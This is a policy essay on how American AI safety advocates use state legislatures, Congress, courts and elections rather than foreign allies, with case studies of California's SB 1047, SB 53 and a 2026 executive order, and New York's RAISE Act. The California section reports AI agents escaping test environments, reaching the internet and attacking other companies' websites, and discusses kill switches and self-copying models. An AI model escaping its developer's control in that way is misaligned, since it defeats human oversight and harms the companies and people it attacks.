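# Domestic politics instead of foreign allies: how AI safety advocates seek to change United States policy

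## Why activists seek foreign allies, and why Americans may not need to

Advocates of AI safety want governments to limit the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence systems, such as the loss of human control over them or their use in building weapons. In the United States they include researchers, nonprofit groups, former employees of AI companies and some legislators. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so a rule that binds them usually has to come from American lawmakers or judges, or at least survive their opposition. Advocates have sought such rules from state governments, Congress, the courts and voters. Some have also asked governments to agree on international "red lines", limits that no country or company may cross. Whether such an agreement would affect American politics depends on what advocates can already win at home and what foreigners could add.

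Since the 1990s, political scientists have studied how foreign allies affect domestic policy, mostly in campaigns over human rights and the environment. Their best-known model explains why activists seek foreign allies and why Americans often have less reason to.

### The boomerang pattern

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described the model in their 1998 book *Activists beyond Borders*. When a government ignores or represses a local group that wants it to change a policy, the group passes information to partners abroad, typically nongovernmental organizations (NGOs). Those partners persuade a foreign government or an international body to press the group's own government. Keck and Sikkink called this a boomerang because the demand leaves the country and returns with more force.

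*Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition* (Sikkink, 2005) describes an example from Chile. Chile had returned to democracy, but an amnesty law still kept victims of the dictatorship from taking their cases to Chilean courts. Activists went to a Spanish court that had the power to try international crimes committed elsewhere, and formed alliances with Spanish prosecutors and a Spanish party. The Spanish case led British police to arrest the former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998. Britain eventually let him go home, but while it held him, Chile's Supreme Court decided that past disappearances were continuing crimes that the amnesty did not cover, and victims could reopen hundreds of cases.

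This pattern occurs only when activists are blocked at home and someone abroad will listen. Few people would take a grievance to Madrid if a court in Santiago would hear it. Sikkink combines these two conditions in a table of four situations, each with its own typical form of activism.

| | International institutions closed | International institutions open |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic institutions closed** | Little activism and few successes | The boomerang pattern |
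| **Domestic institutions open** | Defensive campaigns against international bodies that threaten gains made at home | Mainly domestic work, with the international route in reserve |

For foreign pressure to work, the target government must also want something that outsiders can withhold. In 1998 Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, toured Scandinavia in search of economic contacts, and the Finnish and Swedish governments asked him about two of their citizens who had disappeared under the Argentine junta. He expected similar demands in Paris, where he was due a week later. Hours before he met the French president, an Argentine judge known for loyalty to Menem ordered the detention of Jorge Videla, the junta's former leader. A government with less to gain from those visits might have ignored the requests.

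### Why the United States is an awkward target

*Beyond the Boycott*, a book on labor rights, includes an adapted boomerang diagram that labels the target a "repressive state" and the helpers "democratic states". The United States is usually one of the helpers. Its legislatures hold public hearings, its courts hear suits against the government, and its citizens can organize and publish without fear of prison. By Sikkink's reasoning, activists in such a country will put domestic change first because it is closer to home and addresses their problem more directly.

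Activists can still fail where institutions are open. Sikkink's American example is the movement against the war in Iraq, which faced institutions that were not formally closed but were "rather deaf to its demands". She also stresses that openness varies by issue within one country, as the Chilean amnesty shows. American institutions could therefore be open in general but closed on AI, and a federal law that stopped the states from regulating AI without replacing their rules would make them somewhat more closed on AI. Even then, Congress could repeal the law and voters could elect new members of Congress.

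Leverage is the harder condition to meet. The United States does not depend on foreign aid or loans from international lenders, and it can veto any binding resolution of the United Nations Security Council. Countries with large markets have some power over American companies, which must follow local law to sell there, but that is not the same as power over Congress or the president. The Iraq case again seems relevant, because the invasion went ahead even though foreign governments and the peace movement worked together to deny the war international support.

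Americans can also use the boomerang pattern within their own country. Sikkink compares the pattern to the civil rights movement in the segregated South, where activists too weak to defeat local opponents used tactics designed to bring in the federal government. AI safety advocates can go in the opposite direction, taking a bill that Congress will not pass to a state legislature.

### What has changed since the 1990s

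Later scholars doubt that the boomerang is still the usual form of international advocacy anywhere. Pallas and Bloodgood (2022), in *Beyond the Boomerang*, accept that the theory remains useful but argue that the conditions behind it no longer hold. In the 1990s, a typical campaign linked a weak group in a poor country with a strong NGO in a rich one. Since then, NGOs in poorer countries have built expertise and often work more closely with their own governments, while NGOs from rich countries have lost influence and access. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar*, an essay about the book, gives the example of Mayan beekeepers who joined with local businesses and used Mexican courts against a multinational corporation, without needing a foreign government to press Mexico.

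Pallas and Bloodgood call the broader category "transcalar" advocacy, meaning any effort to change policy that works across levels such as the city, the nation and the world. In their account, activists choose a level, then a target, then whether to work inside institutions or protest outside them, and finally whether they want partners. They treat a foreign ally as one option among several.

Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in a more recent overview, *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy*. More than 130 countries have stepped up repression of NGOs over three decades, mostly through legal and administrative restrictions. Where that happens, an international network may give local groups less leverage than before. Online campaign groups such as MoveOn in the United States mobilize their members to press national politicians rather than seeking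 access to international organizations. Most of the research behind these revisions concerns other countries, so it is only indirect evidence about American politics, but it suggests that a preference for domestic routes is not unique to Americans.

Campaigns can also start with international groups. *Inverting the Boomerang (2016)* describes "inverse" boomerangs, in which international NGOs that are blocked in international policy recruit local activists to help them. Like ordinary boomerang campaigns, these are presumed to speak for local people, but they represent those people less well and are less accountable to them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to agree on limits, could take this form if its organizers turned to American groups to soften Washington's position. An American senator might then reasonably question whether the campaign represented Americans.

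### Five domestic routes

Whether activists seek foreign allies depends heavily on which routes to policy change are open at home. In the United States there are five such routes, and they overlap a good deal.

State legislatures come closest to having a general power to regulate. Each state can pass laws to protect its residents' health, safety and welfare, unless the Constitution or a federal law prevents it. A state can therefore regulate a company based elsewhere that does business with its residents, although courts may strike down a law that burdens interstate trade too heavily. After the legislature passes a bill, the governor can sign or veto it. Legislators can override a veto, in most states with a two-thirds vote of each chamber, but they seldom do.

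Congress can make rules for the whole country, but a bill can fail at many stages. It goes first to a committee, whose chair can block it by never scheduling a vote. In the House of Representatives, a majority can pass what the leadership brings to the floor. In the Senate, opponents can usually hold up a bill until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Both chambers must then approve identical text, and if the president vetoes it, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Any bill unfinished when the two-year Congress ends has to start again. These rules favor a bill's opponents. Congress can also threaten state legislators' work through preemption. The Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject, and one federal statute could cancel the work of many legislatures. The fight over whether to preempt state AI laws has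 lasted several sessions.

Courts act only when someone brings a case. A person who has suffered harm can sue the company responsible, and a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue under consumer protection laws that legislators passed long before modern AI. Advocates can use this route without winning a vote in a legislature. Companies that oppose a new safety law can also go to court and ask a judge to block it, arguing that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law.

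Elections decide who holds all the other offices. Every House seat and about a third of Senate seats are up for election every two years. Many districts lean so heavily to one party that its primary, the earlier vote to pick its candidate, effectively decides who wins the seat. Relatively few people vote in primaries, and money can matter there. AI companies and safety advocates can both use super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

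Public opinion influences politicians by changing what they expect to happen at the next election. Pollsters can measure what people think about a proposal more easily than they can measure salience, which is how much the issue affects a person's choice of candidate. A large majority may favor AI regulation but still choose candidates based on grocery prices, and a politician who knows this can ignore the majority with little risk of losing votes.

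### Treaties that work through people at home

Even if foreign governments have little leverage over Washington, an international agreement might still matter because American citizens could use it. The political scientists Xinyuan Dai and Beth Simmons have developed this idea furthest.

Dai starts from a puzzle. In 1985, as Dai's *Introduction* (2009) to *International Institutions and National Policies* recounts, twenty-one European countries agreed to cut their sulfur emissions by at least 30 percent from the 1980 level, with a deadline of 1993. The cuts were expensive, and since acid rain drifts across borders, much of the benefit went to other countries. Each government thus had a reason to let others do the work. The treaty's monitors measured only total pollution and relied on governments to report their own cuts. Even so, most of the countries reported reaching the target. (Self-reports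 are weak evidence, but some governments reported far larger cuts than they had promised.)

*Why Comply?* (Dai 2005) looks at groups inside each country to explain why a government would comply with an international agreement when no other government could punish it. An agreement creates winners and losers at home. In Dai's game-theoretic model, a government's decision to comply reflects these groups' electoral leverage, or how much they can hurt or help it at the polls, and how well informed they are about what it is doing. International institutions can then have an effect without punishing anyone. *Conclusion* (Dai 2007), the last chapter of the same book, adds that the victims of a broken agreement also help to monitor compliance.

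In the model, the side that favors compliance can lose. Applied to AI, the model suggests that a red line would have little effect if the companies it burdens have more electoral leverage than the voters who want it, or if nobody outside those companies can tell when someone has crossed it.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons similarly argues that ratified human rights treaties can change the national legislative agenda, strengthen lawsuits and help people mobilize. In Simmons's account, citizens have to enforce their own rights because no government cares enough about another country's citizens to do it for them. Simmons finds that treaties improve rights on average, especially in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies.

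Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, explains this result by asking what local people stand to gain from a campaign and how likely they are to win it. Treaties matter least in stable autocracies, where people want rights badly but have almost no chance of winning them, and in stable democracies, where people have the means to be heard but lack a motive because they already enjoy most of the rights in question.

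Simmons's finding about rights is not strong evidence that an AI treaty would fail to change policy in the United States. The reason Simmons gives for stable democracies does not transfer very well, because AI safety advocates are asking for limits that they mostly do not have, which gives them a motive as well as the means. But there are other reasons for caution. The treaties Simmons studied had force because governments had ratified them, and in the United States ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Simmons also notes widespread doubt that international law can restrain the most powerful states.

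Critics have asked why a country needs a treaty when a national law could do the same job. The legal scholar Joel Trachtman argued that a state that means to improve its conduct does not need the treaty, and a state that does not will ignore it. Simmons replies in the 2012 article that duplication is useful because when the same norm is in both a treaty and a constitution, more people watch for violations and there are more places to challenge them. Simmons and two colleagues also found that countries that had ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights later wrote constitutions that resembled it more closely than those of countries that had not. This is a correlation, and governments that like a treaty's contents may both ratify it and copy them.

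Simmons also reports a small experiment. Respondents in the United States and Colombia were asked about limits on the psychological abuse of detainees, and a random half also read that their country had ratified a treaty outlawing it. Among the Americans, 67 percent of those who read about the treaty supported the limits, compared with 56 percent of those who did not. Among the Colombians, the figures were 50 and 37 percent. The respondents were students, faculty and people at international studies conferences, who probably care more about treaties than most voters do.

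Even when an international body sways voters, it may not sway enough of them to change the result. Uhuru Kenyatta won Kenya's 2013 presidential election after the International Criminal Court had indicted him. An analysis on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) compared the vote with polls from before the indictments. It found that they had considerably reduced his support in regions where he began with a moderate following, but had made very little difference in his strongholds or where he was already weak.

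### What an international red line might add

An international red line is a limit on the development or use of AI that governments agree no one may cross. It could be a treaty or a political declaration without legal force, and might cover, for example, AI systems that can launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. A red line could help American advocates in four ways, illustrated below with invented examples.

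Foreign governments could put pressure on Washington from outside. For example, twenty allies might sign a ban on AI systems that copy themselves to new computers without permission, and announce that they will stop sharing their safety test results with the United States until it signs too. This is the original form of the boomerang strategy, and it requires leverage that foreign governments mostly lack.

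An international agreement could supply ready-made text for American laws. For example, a state senator with no technical staff who wanted to regulate dangerous AI experiments could copy a definition of them that international experts had drafted. Something similar has happened in human rights law. The Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo, an Argentine group searching for children whom the dictatorship had taken from their parents, persuaded Argentina's foreign ministry to press for a "right to identity" in the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Sikkink reports that after Argentina ratified the convention, that right gave judges a legal basis to order blood tests.

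Foreign support could assure American lawmakers that the same limit binds rivals. For example, a member of Congress who opposes any cap on the training of powerful models because China would pull ahead might change her vote if China accepted the cap and let inspectors into its data centers. No state legislature or American court can provide that assurance, since none has authority over a Chinese laboratory.

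Finally, foreign support could lend a policy legitimacy with voters or judges. For example, if a company asked a court to strike down a state's ban on a certain kind of AI system as arbitrary, the judge could point out that ninety governments had agreed to the same ban, so the legislators evidently had some reason for theirs.

Any of these may be present without affecting the result. A sponsor might, for example, mention a foreign law in a speech about a bill that was going to pass anyway. The test in each case is whether the result would have differed without the international element. The evidence for this can only be indirect: whether the foreign event came before the decision, whether the wording matches, what reasons the decision-makers gave, and whether similar places reached the same result without foreign help.

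The Grandmothers' treaty articles pass the test fairly clearly, because the children previously had no standing in court under Argentine law. Videla's detention is a less clear case. Argentine lawyers had spent years building the case against him, and Sikkink infers from the timing that the trip to Paris was the final impetus. In Kenya, the indictments changed votes but not the outcome, so they fail the test on the question of who became president.

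## California: from a vetoed bill to a transparency law and an executive order

California has the longest record of what AI safety advocates can win from a state legislature. State AI laws also reach furthest there because California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, according to a statement from the Governor of California (2025). Between 2024 and 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed one AI safety bill, signed a milder one, and then told his staff to reconsider several ideas from the vetoed bill.

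### The bill Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first state or national bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. The bill's supporters warned that AI could spread weapons of mass destruction and dangerous hacking abilities, and argued that California should act if Congress would not.

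In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means proposing it to a legislator and lobbying for it. Three groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organization. Opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, several venture capital firms and some California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made many of them, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

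The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol before they started training a covered model, and to be able to shut the model down promptly and completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon the model had helped to build. Other provisions would have made developers liable for critical harms that their models caused or materially enabled, and required cloud computing companies to monitor customers who were developing AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, describes an early version that would also have created a state body to oversee the development of these models.

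Phillips-Robins and Singer recount the main objections. The shutdown rule alarmed open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and cannot shut down copies that others are running. Critics feared that monitoring by cloud companies would lead to surveillance and force competitors to share business information. They also disliked the fixed threshold of computing power, which might in time cover routine models and miss small ones made dangerous by more efficient training.

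The bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. *California's AI Contradiction*, published by the free-market think tank R Street, quotes his complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" and his demand for rules grounded in "empirical evidence and science". In the same message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not say that AI was safe or that states should leave the subject to Congress.

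Advocates had won clear majorities in both chambers against some of the richest companies in the world, but the governor vetoed the bill. An override would have needed 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, six more than the bill had received, and California legislators have not overridden a governor since around 1980.

### The working group and a narrower bill

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Its central idea was "trust but verify": companies know most about their own models, so they should design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, while government gets ways to check what they publish. According to *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety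 Newsletter, the group's near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

Wiener already had a smaller bill in progress, SB 53, and in July 2025 he rewrote it around these recommendations. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credited the governor's experts by the second sentence. Relying on them was shrewd because Newsom had asked for an evidence-based approach and picked the people to devise it, so he would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed their advice. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final Senate vote, lists as sponsors Economic Security California Action and Encode, which had both sponsored SB 1047, and a newer group called the Secure AI Project.

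Legislators weakened even this version before it reached Newsom. In July the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California Legislature (2025) committee analysis. The final law lets the state's Department of Technology recommend changes, which legislators must then pass. In September committee staff of the California Legislature (2025) noted changes made "to address opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that month. The Senate gave its final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after his veto.

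### What advocates gave up

Much of the comparison below comes from FPF's *California’s SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
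| **Before training** | Safety protocol, cybersecurity protections, shutdown capability | No duties |
| **Before release** | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a transparency report, including a summary of risk assessments |
| **Liability** | New liability for critical harms | None |
| **Shutdown capability** | Required | Not required |
| **Outside audits** | Every year | None required, but the transparency report must describe any outside evaluators' role |
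| **Whistleblowers** | Protected | Protected, though late amendments narrowed who qualifies |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| **Penalties** | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then up to 30% for later violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework every year. The framework must explain how the company identifies and limits catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only its own staff use. The law defines these risks by scale (roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) and by cause, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, or escapes its developer's control. At a 2024 international summit in Seoul, leading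 companies had already promised to publish such frameworks.

Nearly everything that survived from SB 1047 is a duty to disclose. SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and from punishing protected whistleblowers, but it does not itself restrict which models they may train or release. If a company's tests showed that its new model gives expert help with nerve agents, releasing the model could have been illegal under SB 1047. Under SB 53, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment, and may then release the model unless its own framework rules that out. Companies must follow their frameworks, but they write these themselves and can loosen them if they publish the change and a justification. The California Legislature (2025) stated in the bill's findings that it meant to create transparency and that safety would depend partly on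 developers "taking due care".

The penalties shrank as well. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one for the cheapest model it covered, and up to $100 million and $300 million for a model that used $1 billion of computing. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest developer it classes as "large."

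Whistleblower protection was supposed to be the part of SB 53 that did not rely on companies being honest. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed it. The final text mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a dangerous result would have to seek protection under older, more general laws.

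The duties before training, the audits and the liability rules had gone by July, when Wiener followed the working group's priorities, and other provisions were dropped later under pressure from industry. Advocates did not simply trade all of these provisions for Newsom's signature, but everyone negotiating over SB 53 knew that he had vetoed the stronger bill.

### What SB 53 has produced so far

The most visible results are the frameworks, such as the one Anthropic published in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The law is only partly responsible for their contents, since leading companies were already publishing much of the same material voluntarily. Under the law, though, a large developer can no longer quietly stop publishing, and the attorney general can take it to court if it breaks its own commitments.

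The public cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the California Legislature exempted them from public records requests. The office must publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. The same exemption covers companies' assessments of the risk from models they use internally. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required companies to publish those assessments. As of late November 2026, no lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public.

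That silence could mean that companies are complying, or that nobody can tell when they are not. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

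*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gives a kinder assessment of SB 53. Legislators who regulate AI too early may lock in rules that do not work, but those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma, because the evidence it produces now should make the next law better. But among California's remaining tasks, they list making sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, which is a significant gap for a law meant to generate evidence.

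### Rogue agents and the September 2026 order

In the summer and early fall of 2026, the public learned that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' websites. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes what followed. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea. President Donald Trump called the slowdown talk a "conspiracy".

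SB 53 may not have required developers to report these incidents. The law covers a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. An agent that escapes a test and copies another company's customer records causes no physical injury, and lawyers could dispute whether it deliberately evaded safeguards.

On September 18 Newsom signed an executive order. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) does two things. It sets deadlines in May and December 2027 for the Government Operations Agency, which has to carry out two laws on AI auditing that Newsom had signed earlier that month. It also gave the agency until November 16 to recommend changes to state law on at least four subjects:

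- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- having outsiders check the safety documents that companies already file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular tests of whether it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover loss of control, including the recent cases

The last item suggests that Newsom's staff also doubted whether the existing definition was broad enough. SB 1047 had included both outside checks and shutdown capability, and Kuang presents the order as a sign that Newsom had changed his mind about measures he once vetoed.

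A governor's order can direct state agencies, but it cannot by itself impose new safety duties on private companies. Newsom's order did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to install anything. He asked only whether such requirements were technically feasible and likely to work. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), released a few days later, still referred to a "potential" kill switch. It named four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House digital official; Gillian Hadfield, a law and AI scholar; Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor.

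### The November recommendations and the "kill switch"

The agency's recommendations, released on November 18, go beyond SB 1047 in several ways. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

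None of this is law yet. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, surveyed the existing rules the day before the recommendations appeared and concluded that, for now, "it's just SB 53".

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers |
| SB 813 | Signed in September 2026, with criteria for verifiers due by May 2027 | No developer has to undergo an audit; one that does can cite it in court if someone sues |
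| AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026, with a mandatory registry from 2029 | People who audit AI, but not the companies that build it |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | In force since September 18, 2026 | State agencies |
| November recommendations | Proposals | Nobody, unless legislators enact them |

The recommendations use "kill switch" to cover two separate powers. Companies would have to develop containment procedures that let them shut down their own models, and have someone verify that these work. The state could then order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 would have required a similar shutdown capability, but the power to order a shutdown would be a large addition, because a state official could tell a company to turn off a product that millions of people were using.

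Some specialists who had expected little were impressed. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favorable reactions, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, who had thought the kill switch might be "kind of silly" but found the advice on emergency powers useful. Bullock also noted that the recommendations leave legislators to decide who chooses and pays the independent verifiers. This matters because a verifier paid by a company has a reason to go easy on it. A shutdown order would still do nothing about copies of a model outside the developer's control. This is the old objection about open-source models, and it also applies to a rogue agent that has copied itself elsewhere.

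Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next steps depend on his successor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with legislators on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Even so, a new law may not take effect until 2028. Moses explains that California bills ordinarily take effect the January after they pass, and that an urgent bill needs a two-thirds vote. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, asked Newsom to call a special session rather than wait, an idea he had raised in September. Even a strong law would face challenges from the federal government, which has been trying to cancel or block state AI rules.

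### Why Newsom changed course

Newsom moved toward regulating AI twice, probably for different reasons. He signed SB 53 in 2025, before the rogue-agent incidents, so those incidents cannot explain his decision. SB 53 required much less than SB 1047 and followed his own experts' advice, and its main provision covered something leading companies already did to some extent. Company support probably mattered too, but it is hard to separate from the bill's weakness, since Anthropic could endorse SB 53 partly because the bill would place little burden on it.

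The incidents best explain the turn in 2026. The governor was the same, and groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project were already pressing for stronger rules, but the series of attacks by AI agents on real companies was new. Newsom's order cites the attacks, along with apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons using AI, and calls for a definition of reportable incidents that would cover the recent cases. The incidents also provided some of the evidence he had found missing in 2024. They do not explain everything, because both auditing laws had been before the legislature since early 2025, and R Street had already accused Newsom of abandoning his 2024 standards over another AI order, which he signed about 18 months after the veto.

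Advocates mattered less directly. They had spent two years working out what an audit requirement or a shutdown rule might look like, so proposals were ready when the public became alarmed. They did this with few people; Moses cites an estimate that about 15 people work full time on AI safety in California's state legislation. Without their proposals, Newsom might still have responded to the incidents, but perhaps with something vaguer.

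The governor's ambitions are the hardest factor to weigh. Many people expect him to run for president in 2028, and he released the November recommendations in Washington rather than Sacramento. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that he urged Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". He also attacks Trump in his statements at almost every opportunity. But he was ambitious in 2024 as well, when he could side with the technology industry without hurting his prospects. The incidents and the public alarm explain why AI safety had since become worth taking up, though ambition may explain how loudly he did so. Some industry leaders had also called for a slowdown, which the order mentions, and this made the cause safer for a governor who likes to boast about California's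 AI companies.

Foreign governments played no visible part. Newsom explains his reasons at length in the order and mentions no other country's laws or requests. He blames inaction in Washington, and the federal government is the outside government he keeps trying to influence. Kuang mentions China, but as a reason for Trump to speed up AI development.

SB 53 has two faint international traces. Companies had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and the law requires them to explain how they take account of national and international standards. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 four months after Seoul, so the promises were plainly not enough to get that stronger bill signed, but they may have made the later, weaker SB 53 easier to write.

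The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement could be harder for a state to adopt alone than a transparency law. A company loses little by publishing a safety framework that its Chinese competitors do not have to publish, but it could lose its lead under a cap that does not apply to them.

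## New York and Illinois: how the law spread and what it took from abroad

In June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53, New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no such ban and copies much of SB 53. Illinois enacted a third version in July 2026 and added annual independent audits. An international red line might, among other things, give lawmakers ready-made text, and these three laws offer a test of that idea because they share so much wording.

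### New York's ban on dangerous releases

Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. Most of it resembled SB 53, requiring the largest developers to write and publish safety protocols and report incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) went further by barring large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a serious crime that a model committed with no meaningful human involvement.

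This ban is the closest the recent state bills come to a red line. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and could have asked a judge to stop a release. The ban also covered a company's own use of its model, except for purposes such as training and testing. But the bill did not say when a risk becomes unreasonable, and no official would have approved models in advance, so each developer would have judged its own model first. New York also had an American precedent for the ban in SB 1047.

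Technology companies and their trade groups wanted the sentence removed. According to WSHU's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025), their lobbyists told Hochul, the state's Democratic governor, that it was vague and could stifle innovation. The trade group NetChoice had made a similar complaint about the whole bill in its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025), which called standards such as "unreasonable risk" "perilously ambiguous" because nobody can foresee every misuse of a general-purpose technology. A letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* objected to any regulation of models before release. In the AI Alliance's *Statement in Opposition to NY RAISE Act* (2025), open-source developers again raised the problem of downloaded copies, as they had against SB 1047, and predicted a de facto ban on large open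 models in New York.

Bores replied that if a company's own testing shows an unreasonable risk, the company shouldn't release the model. He compared a company that releases it anyway to the tobacco companies, which knew that cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them. The comparison fits a developer that hides bad test results. But the bill did not limit its ban to dangers that a company's own tests had found, so the critics had a point about its vagueness.

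### How Hochul rewrote the bill

NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had failed to stop the bill in the legislature. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that by November they were lobbying Hochul instead. New York's procedure gives its governor more room to change a bill than Newsom had. She can negotiate changes after a bill passes and sign it on the understanding that legislators will enact them the following year.

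Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with SB 53, almost word for word, according to two people who had seen her edits and spoke to Lapowsky for *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. This went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, wanted, because the group preferred some of RAISE's wording to California's. Parents who had campaigned against social media companies urged her to hold firm.

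She signed the bill on December 19, 2025, and the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the June text, including the ban, and replaced it with a new article that does not limit the release of dangerous models. It also removed the separate duty to put appropriate safeguards in place before release.

Hochul's reasons for this are not entirely clear. Her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That fairly describes the ban, but she also wanted to cut the $10 million penalty, which was specific. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, think it likely that SB 53's approach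 seemed less vulnerable to an industry backlash. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the super PAC then attacking Bores, who was running for Congress, had "scared her". Her office denied that donations affect her decisions, and Bores himself had just held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign. Hochul also acknowledged that President Trump's new executive order against state AI laws had become part of her decision.

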